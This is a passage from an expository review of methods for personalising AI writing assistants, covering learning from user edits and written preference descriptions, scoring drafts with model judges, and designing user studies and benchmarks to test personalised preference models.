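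It shows that a factorised model can work with demonstrations. Ruth's six emails, with ten drafts for each, would give at least 60 pairs, more than any method in the table above needed from a new person. The pairs could be the email against each draft, as in DITTO, or a closer draft against a more distant one. Pairs built from six similar emails would reveal less about her preferences than 60 real choices, and the shared dimensions would still have to come from other people's comparisons. Still, fitting ten weights to six emails is much less ambitious than fitting a whole reward model to them.

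A further test makes it doubtful that any of these scorers was personalised in practice. When the researchers gave each trained method, including their own network, another user's data in place of the right user's, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008. They explain that the language model had the person's summary in its prompt when it wrote the 64 responses, so all of them were already written for that person. The scorer only had to judge which one came closest to what the person would write.

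If that judgement barely depends on who the person is, the network has learned something that holds for people in general, such as how long reviewers' explanations are or how plainly they write. This is useful, and it may be why the network does well with so little history. But a customised preference model should give Ruth and Tomas different scores for the same email, and on this data the network would give them nearly the same score. The result might differ on the other six datasets, since headlines and tweets vary more from person to person, and the same swap would be easy to run on them.

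### Whether overlap measures preference

Ma and colleagues argue that overlap with a person's text captures their stylistic choices, and that measures based on meaning would ignore the details that show personal style. That is plausible for drafts that say the same thing in different words, such as "Your rehearsal has moved" and "Please be advised of a change to your rehearsal", only one of which sounds like Ruth.

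The measure is unreliable when drafts differ in content. If a third draft tells the quartet, "Your rehearsal has moved to Tuesday at six," it shares seven of Ruth's eight words in order and scores 0.88, well above the 0.63 for the short draft with the right day, although Ruth would never send it. BLEU has the same problem. Across thousands of prompts, a scorer can't predict which drafts with wrong facts will happen to match the person's wording, so these errors may add more noise than bias. But it can't learn from the labels that a wrong day matters more than a different preposition. A developer would still need a calendar check or a general reward model to reject such drafts.

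Some of the overlap also reflects facts the model could not have inferred. Wu and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who liked the sound of some headphones but couldn't get them to stay in. A response that happens to mention this complaint will share more words with the review than one that mentions a different complaint, even though the difference has nothing to do with the reviewer's taste in writing.

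In the three question-and-answer datasets, the users asked the questions and did not write the reference answers, although the paper describes the reference as the user's own writing in all nine datasets. The original data came with criteria for a good answer instead of answers, and Ma and colleagues took the reference answers from Personalized RewardBench, a test of reward models. Overlap with such an answer may indicate what the user would like to read, but it isn't evidence of how they write.

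The warm refusals that Ruth admires but rarely manages to write do slightly better here than under DITTO. If she sent a plain refusal, every word that a brief, warm draft shares with hers raises its score, so it may still outrank most of the pool. But each added word of warmth lowers its score, and the plainest draft will usually rank first. Overlap cannot score a draft above what the person wrote, even when the draft is better.

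All the results for the network and the style profiles therefore depend on an assumption that none of these experiments tested with people. Ma and colleagues leave a human study of style consistency to future work. To measure preference, such a study would have to show the original writers two drafts from the same pool, one chosen by the network and one at random, and ask which they would rather send.

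## Inferring a written description of preferences from samples and edits

If Ruth uses an assistant through its maker's website, she can't train it, because she has no access to its weights or token probabilities and can only change what goes into the prompt. She may also want to see and correct what the assistant has concluded about her. In either case, a language model can study her writing and put her preferences into words, such as "Answer first. Two sentences at most. No good wishes." The assistant then reads this description before each draft.

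Once an assistant drafts her emails, Ruth also produces a new kind of data, because she edits the drafts before sending them.

### One edited email, read three ways

Suppose a teacher asks to bring forty pupils to a rehearsal. The model drafts, "Dear Ms Okafor, I hope you are well. We would be delighted to welcome forty pupils on Tuesday at two." Ruth changes this to, "Dear Ms Okafor, We can take forty pupils on Tuesday at two. Please use the side door."

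If we treat the edit as a demonstration, we use only the final text. SFT raises the probability of all 17 words, including the greeting she did not change.

We can treat the edit as a comparison in which the final text is preferred to the draft. Suppose the reference model gives the draft a log probability of −30 and the final text −50. DPO starts with both implicit rewards at zero and a loss of 0.69. If training moves the draft to −35 and the final text to −45, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are −0.5 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.31. The greeting does not affect the loss, because both texts open with it and any policy gives it the same probability in each. "I hope you are well" does affect the loss, because it appears only in the draft, which SFT does not train on.

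Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, add a third reading, which treats the amount of editing as a cost. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in whole words, Ruth's edit took 15 changes, with five to delete the good wishes, five to turn "would be delighted to welcome" into "can take", and five to add the words about the door. A model that predicted this cost from the draft alone would be a customised preference model, since a low cost means a draft she would hardly change. Misra and colleagues analyse this option mathematically but don't test it.

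The comparison needs some justification, because Ruth made one of the two texts out of the other. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that she edits $y$ into $y'$. Misra and colleagues assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If a user is four times as likely to edit a long reply into a short one as the reverse, her ideal policy writes the short reply four times as often as the long one. Edited pairs then follow the Bradley-Terry model.

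They also quantify the harm from using SFT on half-finished edits. If Ruth has at least a 30% chance of turning any draft into her ideal reply, the proof guarantees only that her edited emails are at most 70% as far from the ideal as the drafts were. More edits of the same drafts don't close the remaining gap, but editing the improved model's drafts would shrink it further with each round of training.

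Misra and colleagues tested both readings on users simulated by a language model with a hidden list of preferences. Thorough editors applied the whole list each time, and partial editors applied only some of it. The table shows how much the users edited the drafts on 200 new tasks, as a share of the draft's length.

| Training on edits | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
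|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO + SFT loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On summaries, SFT learned a lot from thorough editors and almost nothing from partial ones, as the theory predicts. DPO did well on emails but badly on summaries, and its policies tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Adding the SFT loss to DPO helped a lot on summaries but not on emails. The same addition did little for Cheng and colleagues' reward models, but here the policy has to write the text, and the SFT loss can counter the fall in probability that Xiao and colleagues saw with SPIN.

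These experiments used 10,000 edited emails and 20,000 edited summaries. At five edits per working day, Ruth would need about eight years to produce 10,000.

### Edits that add what only the person knew

The model's prompt didn't mention the side door, so training on Ruth's email would teach the model to make up directions. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Actionable Feedback* that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited in a medical documentation product contain at least one edit that the model's input doesn't support. The estimate comes from 30,000 patient encounters. The researchers all worked or interned at Abridge AI, which sells such software.

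Real clinical edits aren't public, so the researchers trained models on simulated edits to hospital summaries. Training on every edit brought the models' summaries closer to what clinicians write but also made the models add content that their input didn't support. When the researchers reverted the edits that added unsupported content before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to their input. The researchers also reverted edits that reflected personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points, because the model had to serve every clinician. Ruth's developer would want to keep her stylistic edits and remove only the unsupported facts.

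### From an edit to a stored description

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to learn from edits without training the model. In the general setting, called PRELUDE, an assistant infers a description of the user's preferences from past edits and tries to keep the total amount of future editing low. The paper's algorithm for this setting, CIPHER, handles each task in four steps.

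1. It converts the task's text into a list of numbers and finds the past tasks with the most similar lists, usually five.
2. A language model merges the descriptions stored with those tasks into one.
3. The assistant writes a draft with the merged description in its prompt.
4. The person edits the draft. If they change very little, CIPHER stores the description it just used. Otherwise, the language model writes a new description that explains the edit, and CIPHER stores that.

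The exception for light edits is needed because a language model asked to explain an unedited draft would infer that the person has no preferences. After the email to the school, CIPHER might store "plain, direct wording; no good wishes; adds practical directions", and retrieve this description when another school writes.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. The user's hidden preference depended on the source of the text. For example, the user wanted brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages, and informal emails with no closing when writing to friends. The assistant was not told which source a text came from. GPT-4 simulated the user in two stages. It first judged whether a draft satisfied the preference, and edited the draft only if it didn't. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to edit drafts without judging them first, it changed every draft, including good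 ones.

The table gives the total number of token changes over 200 tasks, averaged over three runs.

| What the assistant uses | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five similar past tasks | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true description | 6,573 | 1,851 |

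CIPHER reduced editing by 32% on summaries and 68% on emails. Gao and colleagues report 73% for emails, but that figure comes from a variant that used a different similarity measure and had results that varied more between runs. On summaries, CIPHER achieved only 37% of the reduction possible with the true description.

Using one description for every kind of text made the summaries worse than using none, so Ruth should keep separate descriptions for refusals and for directions to visiting schools.

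Many of the inferred descriptions were wrong. Only 48% of those for summaries were closest to the correct hidden preference rather than to another source's, compared with 20% for guessing. For scientific abstracts, the simulated user wanted something like a tweet with emojis, but all three published examples of the inferred descriptions specify bullet points, which the user wanted for Wikipedia pages. A person who read such a description could correct it in seconds, but the simulated user had no opportunity to do so.

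### Whether people edit like simulated users

Gao and colleagues also had three people edit 20 texts, some written with CIPHER's descriptions and some with the true ones. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's texts unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true descriptions. But the researchers had told the editors which preferences to apply, so the test doesn't show that CIPHER can infer a person's own preferences.

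In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried simplified versions of these methods on 30 people, who each edited ten summaries for either children or busy managers. With simulated users, the drafts improved after a single edit, both when past edits went into the prompt and when the model kept a running description of the user's preferences. With real people, only the drafts written from a running description improved significantly. That group had eight people, who mostly cut sentences and showed signs of fatigue, and Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method for the improvement.

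People's edits also differed from those of simulated users. Summaries that people edited for children averaged 88 tokens, while those edited by GPT-4o, the simulated user, averaged 157. An assistant tuned to GPT-4o's edits would therefore write summaries much longer than people want.

In one case, the model wrote that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but its later summaries were no shorter. The note described a change to one draft without giving the length before or after, so it set no target for the next draft. If a user cuts an email to two sentences, the description should specify "two sentences", not "shorter".

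The amount of editing is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, since someone in a hurry may send a mediocre draft unchanged. Participants rated each summary before editing it, and the correlation between their ratings and the number of changes was only −0.32.

### Descriptions from complete writing samples

A draft influences the person who edits it, so *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) infers preference descriptions from texts the person wrote independently, such as Ruth's six emails.

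Like TICL, PROSE has a model redo the person's past tasks and compare the results with the originals, but it uses the differences to revise a written description of their preferences. The model then writes again from the new description, for up to five rounds. Next, PROSE splits the description into single preferences, checks each against up to three relevant earlier samples, and drops any that the samples don't support. If one of Ruth's emails mentions the side door, the model may add "gives directions to the entrance" to the description, and PROSE would then drop it because her other emails don't give directions.

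Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also built a benchmark, PLUME, because they found PRELUDE's preferences too repetitive and too close to what models do anyway. GPT-4o plays the user and writes five samples for each set of preferences. A language model then rates how clearly new texts show each true preference, from −2 to 2. The table averages results from four models, and its last column rescales them so that 0% is the score with no description and 100% is the score with the true one.

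| What the assistant uses | Rating | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| No description | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER, one similar past task | 0.14 | 40% |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| Samples in the prompt | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and samples | 1.49 | 88% |
| The true description | 1.83 | 100% |

PROSE beats CIPHER by 33 points, but about two-thirds of that lead comes from better-worded prompts. The extra rounds and the consistency check account for the rest, with the check adding less than 2 points.

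Putting the samples in the prompt worked better than either kind of description, except with GPT-4o, where PROSE was very slightly ahead. The samples conveyed form better, such as the style of a tweet, while descriptions conveyed tone better, such as being sharply critical. Using both worked best on average. Sixteen people compared texts from the combined method with texts from samples alone, and the combined method won 69% of the time. But the preferences belonged to invented users, so nobody was judging imitations of their own writing.

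A description can produce good drafts without describing the person accurately. PROSE's descriptions led to much better writing than CIPHER's, but a judge rated them 1.49 for similarity to the true ones, hardly above CIPHER's 1.46. The true description scored 3.87. Sorting a description's parts by length, instead of leaving them in the model's order, lowered performance by 11%. These descriptions seem to work partly as prompts that suit a particular model, so Ruth still has reason to read the description even when the drafts are good.

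### Learning from what people reply

Many people never edit a draft, but tell the chatbot what was wrong with it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that 27% of user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations repeated a request with feedback. They had a model rewrite the original answer to follow the feedback, and treated the rewrite as better than the original. The user never saw the rewrite, so their preference for it is an inference. Most of the benefit disappeared when poor rewrites weren't filtered out.

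A model also summarises each user's past conversations as a written persona. Jin and colleagues include this persona when they train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, so that the Llama model learns to use it. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether the Llama model's answers or ChatGPT's original ones suited the user better. The Llama model's win rate rose from 38.2% before training to 54.6% after it, and to 62.5% with a persona in the prompt.

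Adding a persona to the untrained model's prompt raised its win rate by only 1.6 points. The model had written that persona itself, and the persona may have been too vague or wrong, since models in PLUME followed a true and specific description almost perfectly. If retraining isn't possible, a description written by a stronger model and corrected by Ruth might help more.

### What a description keeps and what it loses

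Reading the description lets Ruth fix two problems that her emails can't solve. If it says "leaves out parking details", she will notice that the model inferred the wrong preference from her old template, and she will change the line. She can also add that she wants brief, warm refusals, which her emails rarely contain.

A written description is easier to check if each claim comes with evidence. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) infers researchers' preferences from papers they wrote or chose, and its prompt requires the model to cite the papers that support each inference. If the same rule applied here, Ruth could open the emails cited for "leaves out parking details" and see that they all date from the time of the template.

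A description also applies to tasks she has never done with the assistant. "Answer first" makes sense for a notice to volunteers, whereas a scorer trained on her emails would have to generalise from quite different text. She can also give the description to another assistant, though the results on word order suggest it may work less well there.

She loses whatever the model doesn't notice or words convey badly. "Concise" could mean 20 words or 80, and "warm" hides most of what makes one person's refusals different from another's. "Usually terse" doesn't show whether she is terse 60% or 95% of the time. People don't describe their own taste well either, and DITTO outperformed prompts that participants had written for themselves. A few complete emails in the prompt can supply some of what the description leaves out, which is probably why combining the two did best in PLUME.

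### Scoring drafts against a description

A description becomes a preference model when a second language model, the judge, scores responses against it. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that gives an answer 0 to 2 points on each of several written criteria. The reward is the average of these points, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The criteria come with the dataset, but a description of Ruth's preferences could supply them instead.

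Suppose her preferences are at most two sentences, the answer first, no good wishes, and warm refusals. One draft gets 2, 2, 2 and 0 points out of 2 on these criteria, for an average score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another gets 2, 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 0.88, so the judge prefers it. If putting the answer first counted for half the total and the other criteria split the rest equally, the scores would be 0.83 and 0.75, and the first draft would win. A description rarely says how much each preference matters, so a judge that weights them equally can prefer the wrong draft even when every line of the description is correct.

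Jin and colleagues tested a reward model that reads a written persona. They used it to score 64 answers to each prompt, then trained the policy to prefer the best answer to the worst. The policy's win rate on how well its answers suited the user was 61.0%, compared with 52.7% when the reward model had no persona. However, o3 judged the answers against a persona it had inferred itself, so the test mostly measures agreement between two models' descriptions of the same user.

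*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 participants compare answers to their own past questions, one written with facts and preferences from their ChatGPT history and one without. Given the same information, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 58.1% of their clear choices, and 59.6% when it also had written criteria. Always choosing the answer without personal information would have scored 55.0%.

The judge chose the answer that used personal information 67% of the time, while the participants chose it only 45% of the time. A judge given Ruth's description might similarly favour a draft that conspicuously follows every preference on the list. Amirizaniani and colleagues' full reward also subtracts points when an answer resembles a generic one, which could lower the scores of her plainest replies.

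Learning how much each criterion matters helped far more than writing the criteria down. Accuracy rose to 72.8% with weights fitted to other participants' choices. There may be little room to improve on this, because when ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they repeated their clear choices only 73.9% of the time. The two largest weights were for headings and length, neither of which requires knowing anything about the person. The weights describe what these users liked on average, and Ruth's may differ. But with four criteria there are only four weights to fit, so the 10 to 20 comparisons that Shenfeld and colleagues asked of each new user might be enough to fit hers.

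## Testing whether the model has learned the person's preferences

A scorer built from Ruth's emails might give its highest scores to short drafts that put the answer in the first line. It may have learned what she prefers, or only how she writes. Most experiments so far can't distinguish the two, because they measured resemblance to the person's text or used a language model as judge. A developer could test this by asking Ruth which she would rather send from each of several pairs of unfamiliar drafts answering new enquiries, then checking whether the scorer predicts her choices, and does so better than a scorer built for somebody else.

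### A test with Ruth as the judge

The test has five steps, and the claim can fail at any of them.

1. The developer stops all training and waits for new enquiries. The original model writes 16 drafts for each one. Ruth compares the draft with the highest score to another that the developer picks at random, and chooses the one she would send. She sees them in random order and doesn't know which is which.
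2. The developer builds a second scorer from Tomas's emails in the same way. Ruth compares the draft that her scorer ranks first with the draft that his ranks first, and Tomas judges the same pairs.
3. The developer builds a third scorer from comparisons, for which Ruth gets as many minutes as she spent on her demonstrations. She then compares its top drafts with those of the scorer built from demonstrations.
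4. Ruth compares drafts in her usual style with drafts she may like better, such as a plain refusal and a warm one of the same length.
5. The developer trains the policy to raise the learned score, and Ruth compares its new drafts with drafts from before the training.

Beating random drafts shows little about Ruth's preferences, since a general reward model might do it too. The test therefore has Tomas judge the pairs as well. If Ruth's scorer wins 65% of them when she judges and 40% when he does, it has learned something about her taste. Winning 63% with Tomas would instead mean it has learned what makes a good booking email. When Ma and colleagues gave their scorers the wrong user's data, the results hardly changed, so a scorer that does well against random drafts could easily fail this comparison.

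The third step has to count Ruth's time accurately. If a careful reply takes her four minutes and a comparison takes one, an hour gives 15 demonstrations or 60 comparisons. Emails she has already sent take only the time she spends choosing them. The comparisons should use fresh drafts as the policy improves, because outdated pairs put DPO at a disadvantage in the DITTO experiment. Half an hour of each is also worth trying, since the two kinds of data have different gaps.

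### How many judgements it takes

Suppose the scorer's true win rate is $p$. The number of independent judgements needed to distinguish it from a coin toss is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference four times in five. For a win rate of 60%, the fraction is (0.98 + 0.41)/0.10, or about 13.9, and squaring it gives about 194 judgements. A win rate of 70% requires only 47 judgements, while 55% requires 783.

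Twenty judgements leave a margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or about 22 points. If Ruth chose the scorer's draft 12 times out of 20, its true win rate could be from about 38% to 82%. She would have to choose it 15 times to rule out a true win rate of 50%, and that would happen only about one time in eight if the true rate were 60%.

People's inconsistency raises these numbers further. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons, they chose the same side 68% of the time, counting slight preferences as well as clear ones. If every judgement has the same chance $c$ of matching the person's settled preference, two judgements agree with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $c$ is 0.8. A perfect scorer would then match only 80% of the person's judgements. A scorer that picks the draft Ruth really prefers 60% of the time would match only 56% of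 her judgements, and distinguishing this from chance would take 543 judgements.

At a minute each, even 194 judgements would take Ruth more than three hours, compared with the hour she spent supplying training data. If she were willing to make that many comparisons, the developer might do better to train on most of them. The full test therefore makes more sense for a developer who wants to know whether a method works before offering it to many users. Ruth could judge just 20 pairs, which would be enough to expose a scorer that is badly wrong.

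### What one person's judgements can show

To test whether the scorer works for Ruth, all 194 judgements could come from her. Each should concern a different enquiry, because ten judgements about one awkward refusal provide mostly the same information.

Ruth's judgements alone would be almost no evidence of whether the method works for people at large. Suppose it suits half of all users, with a win rate of 80%, and fails the other half, with a win rate of 40%. The average is 60%, but with enough data from Ruth, the estimate would approach 80% or 40%, depending on which half she belongs to. Its margin of error would be small, yet it would be wrong for everyone in the other half.

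Collecting several judgements from each of several people is better, but these judgements still carry less information than the same number of independent ones. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of judgements by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's judgements are. In this example, $\rho$ is the variance of the users' win rates (0.04) divided by the total variance of a judgement (0.24), or about 0.17. If ten people make 20 judgements each, the divisor is 4.2, so their 200 judgements carry as much information as 48 independent ones. Matching 194 independent judgements would take 41 people making 20 judgements each.

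### When people prefer a text they didn't write

Methods such as DITTO assume that a person prefers their own text to the model's draft. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) tested something close to this assumption. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinion on three political proposals. One of three chatbots then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal. Participants could edit the chatbot's version before choosing which version they would rather use to explain their opinion.

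Participants preferred the chatbot's version in 63% of 4,503 cases and their own in 16%. They had edited the chatbot's version in 23% of cases, so light editing can't explain the result. Most of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. If DITTO had labelled these pairs, it would have marked the wrong text as the winner most of the time. Ruth's case is more favourable, because she writes booking emails every day, whereas these participants were writing about topics they hadn't chosen.

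Making a text more faithful to its writer can make the writer like it less. Röttger and colleagues found that chatbots made people's opinions seem more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, they trained reward models to predict how strong an opinion readers would see in a text, had the chatbot write several versions, and kept the one predicted to be closest in strength to the writer's own paragraph. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but it also lowered the share of writers who preferred the chatbot's version from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the selected versions also seemed less clear and confident. The experiment matched only the strength of an opinion, but a scorer that rewards closeness to Ruth's emails could have the same effect.

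People are also unreliable judges of whether a text sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit a model's drafts for tasks where personal style mattered to them. The participants often felt that the edited texts represented their style, but by an automatic measure the texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' own. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model noticed that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without one. The tester should therefore ask Ruth which draft she would send, which may not be the one that sounds most like her.

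Some evidence suggests that matching a person's style can make drafts more acceptable to them, even though people don't always want the closest imitation. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), adapting a writing assistant to each writer's style raised the share of suggested text they used by about five percentage points, and they felt more ownership of the result.

### How well models imitate ordinary writers

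A developer could try to measure style automatically instead of relying on human judgements. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto et al., 2025) applied several automatic measures to models' imitations of 400 ordinary writers. Each model received a summary of a text by one of these writers, with or without five other samples of that person's writing, and wrote its own version.

One classifier picked the five most likely writers from the 50 to 150 in the collection, and succeeded if the right person was among them. Another classified the imitation and the original as having the same author or different authors. The table gives the success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the first classifier's results on the writers' real texts for comparison.

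| Kind of text | Identified, no samples | Identified, five samples | Identified, real texts | Same author, no samples | Same author, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% | 86% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% | 10% | 21% |

The second classifier attributed 96% of the emails to the right person when the model was given samples of that person's writing, and 86% when it was given none. To reach 86% without samples, the classifier must have relied largely on the topic, which came from the summary. A developer who reported only the 96% would greatly overstate how much the model had learned about each writer. A control with another person's samples would expose the mistake.

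Identifying the writer is a more useful measure for emails, and identification rose from 29% to 60%. Giving the models more samples, up to ten, made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new email lowered identification from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models on a smaller set of emails. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of the person's range. If Ruth puts emails in a prompt, she should probably include other kinds besides refusals.

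Newer models did badly on a stricter test. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) asked six models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their unusually consistent styles, from three reviews by each. An imitation succeeded if it was as close to the person's reviews as two texts by the same author usually are. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded, while Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 32.5%.

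But Gemini had copied much of its text. Across all the reviewers, Gupta and Ishihara found 743 generated sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same people. When instructed not to copy, the model still produced 690. Any score based on closeness to a person's writing can reward copying, including word overlap and the implicit reward of an overtrained policy. Ruth might not object if the model reused a sentence about the side door, but she would object if it copied last month's rehearsal time.

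Outside readers can't easily judge in Ruth's place either. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports that when annotators were asked which of two texts was closer to a stranger's style, most of their answers were undecided.

### Whether readers like faithful imitations

In their book-imitation study, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers about style and quality separately, so the results can show whether the two are correlated. The readers included 516 college-educated general readers as well as the readers with training in creative writing. Both groups compared passages by a model with passages by trained writers, and in each pair both passages imitated the same well-known author. The table shows how often readers chose the model's passage. The figures for prompted models are converted from the odds ratios in the paper.

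| Readers | Prompted: style | Prompted: quality | Tuned on the author: style | Tuned on the author: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in creative writing | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

Tuning a model on one author's work made readers like its writing more, which supports learning from demonstrations. For the typical author, though, the model's win rate rose by 34 points on imitating the author's style and by only 13 points on perceived quality. Part of the improvement in quality may also be unrelated to the author, because tuning removed clichés and other common features of machine-written text. A detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as machine-written, compared with 3% of those from tuned models.

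The results for prompted models depended on who judged. Trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the model's for quality. General readers also barely agreed with each other, even about passages from tuned models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.12 for quality, compared with 0.67 for trained readers. With so little agreement, a 70% win rate among general readers is a poor guide to what any one of them likes.

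None of the imitated authors took part as judges, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have preferred the tuned model's passages to their own, or wanted to publish them. Testing whether a model has learned Ruth's preferences requires asking her.

### Personalized RewardBench

Testing with real users is slow, so developers want a fixed benchmark that predicts how useful a personalised scorer will be. *Personalized RewardBench* contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a public dataset that also provides, for each question, the user's past posts and a list of what that user needs from the answer.

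The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write a preferred answer to satisfy the user's list and a rejected answer to avoid everything on it. For example, if someone with a problem at work needed advice on talking to their supervisor, the rejected answer would discuss only technical matters. This tests whether a scorer can identify the content a person needs, so it reveals little about whether the scorer can judge how Ruth likes her emails to sound.

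Five annotators divided up the answers and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers had faulty answers rewritten. For how well they met the user's listed needs, preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three subjects, and rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. The researchers say the answers differ only in how well they meet these needs, but the preferred ones also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The annotators checked the answers against a written list, and the users themselves never chose between answers.

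Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked between 72% and 76% of pairs correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. When Gemini received the user's list, it scored between 98% and 99%, so the pairs are easy to rank for a model given the user's needs.

Scores above 70% without such knowledge are surprising for a test of personal preference. The researchers attribute them to the overlap between what one user needs and what most people find helpful. Style may also contribute. A simple classifier trained on similar pairs ranked between 61% and 65% of answers correctly using only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of". But rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so they probably weren't relying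 on exact phrasing.

Putting a user's past posts directly in the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Training a separate model to turn the posts into a list of likely needs worked better, and often raised accuracy above what it was with no information about the user.

To check whether the benchmark predicts practical results, the researchers used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers by a small Qwen model. A larger Qwen model then rated the chosen answers against each user's list. The correlation between a reward model's rank on the benchmark and its rank on this task was 0.26. It was 0.37 when they used the reward models to train the small model instead of to choose its answers. Two older personalised benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

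The researchers greatly overstate their results when they call their benchmark a faithful predictor. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to rule out chance. The most useful reward model, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM, did rank first on the benchmark. But the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM ranked last of the six on the benchmark and second on both practical tasks.

### Replacing the person with a model judge

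A language model can make thousands of judgements in the time Ruth makes 20, and most results on personalised writing depend on a language model judge. Whether it can replace her depends on what it has to judge. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the judge preferred the same answer as the human annotators in 97.5% of pairs, but it had a list of the user's needs, and the answers were designed to satisfy or violate them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 had to work out what people would prefer, and it predicted their choices only slightly better than chance. A judge of Ruth's drafts would also have to work out what she would prefer.

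Model judges also tend to favour answers that look personalised, as GPT-5.2 did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A general Skywork reward model favoured them even more, choosing the personalised answer 81% of the time when it had the user's information. Users liked such answers less when the model was told to include personal details wherever possible. A developer who trained a model using this kind of judge could therefore make Ruth's drafts worse.

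Judges can also prefer whichever answer comes first. Developers usually correct for this by showing each pair in both orders, as Wiliński and colleagues did. The correction is worthwhile, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, combining the two orders hardly changed GPT-5.2's accuracy because answer order wasn't its main problem.

The size of an improvement can depend on the judge too. *Small Is Enough* (2026) had several models rate how machine-like texts seemed, from 0 to 10. The texts included paragraphs that a model had edited, and versions that a small tuned model had rewritten in the user's style. ChatGPT rated the rewritten versions 3.1 points less machine-like than the edited ones, while Claude rated them only 0.6 points less. All four judges whose ratings are given separately rated the rewritten versions as less machine-like, so comparisons by one judge can still be informative.

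Specialised detectors have similar problems. When Wang and colleagues gave models five samples of a person's emails, the detector GPTZero classed 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations as human but only 17% of GPT-4o's, even though the two models did equally well on the same-author test. The researchers suspect that GPTZero is better at detecting text from GPT models, which would make its results a poor measure of style.

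A model judge is most useful for checking things that Ruth has already put into words, such as whether a draft has more than two sentences. For anything else, the developer should first compare the judge's choices with a few dozen of hers. If they rarely agree, thousands more judgements from the model won't help.

### Judging again after optimisation

A scorer can choose well among ordinary drafts and still be a bad target for training. In *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, all six reward models improved on the untrained model in all three subjects when they were used to pick the best of 16 answers. When the researchers trained the policy on the same rewards, without a KL penalty, results fell below those of the untrained model in 7 of the 18 cases. With the 20-billion-parameter InternLM as the reward model, choosing among answers raised the score on questions about society from 0.138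 to 0.193, but training lowered it to 0.009.

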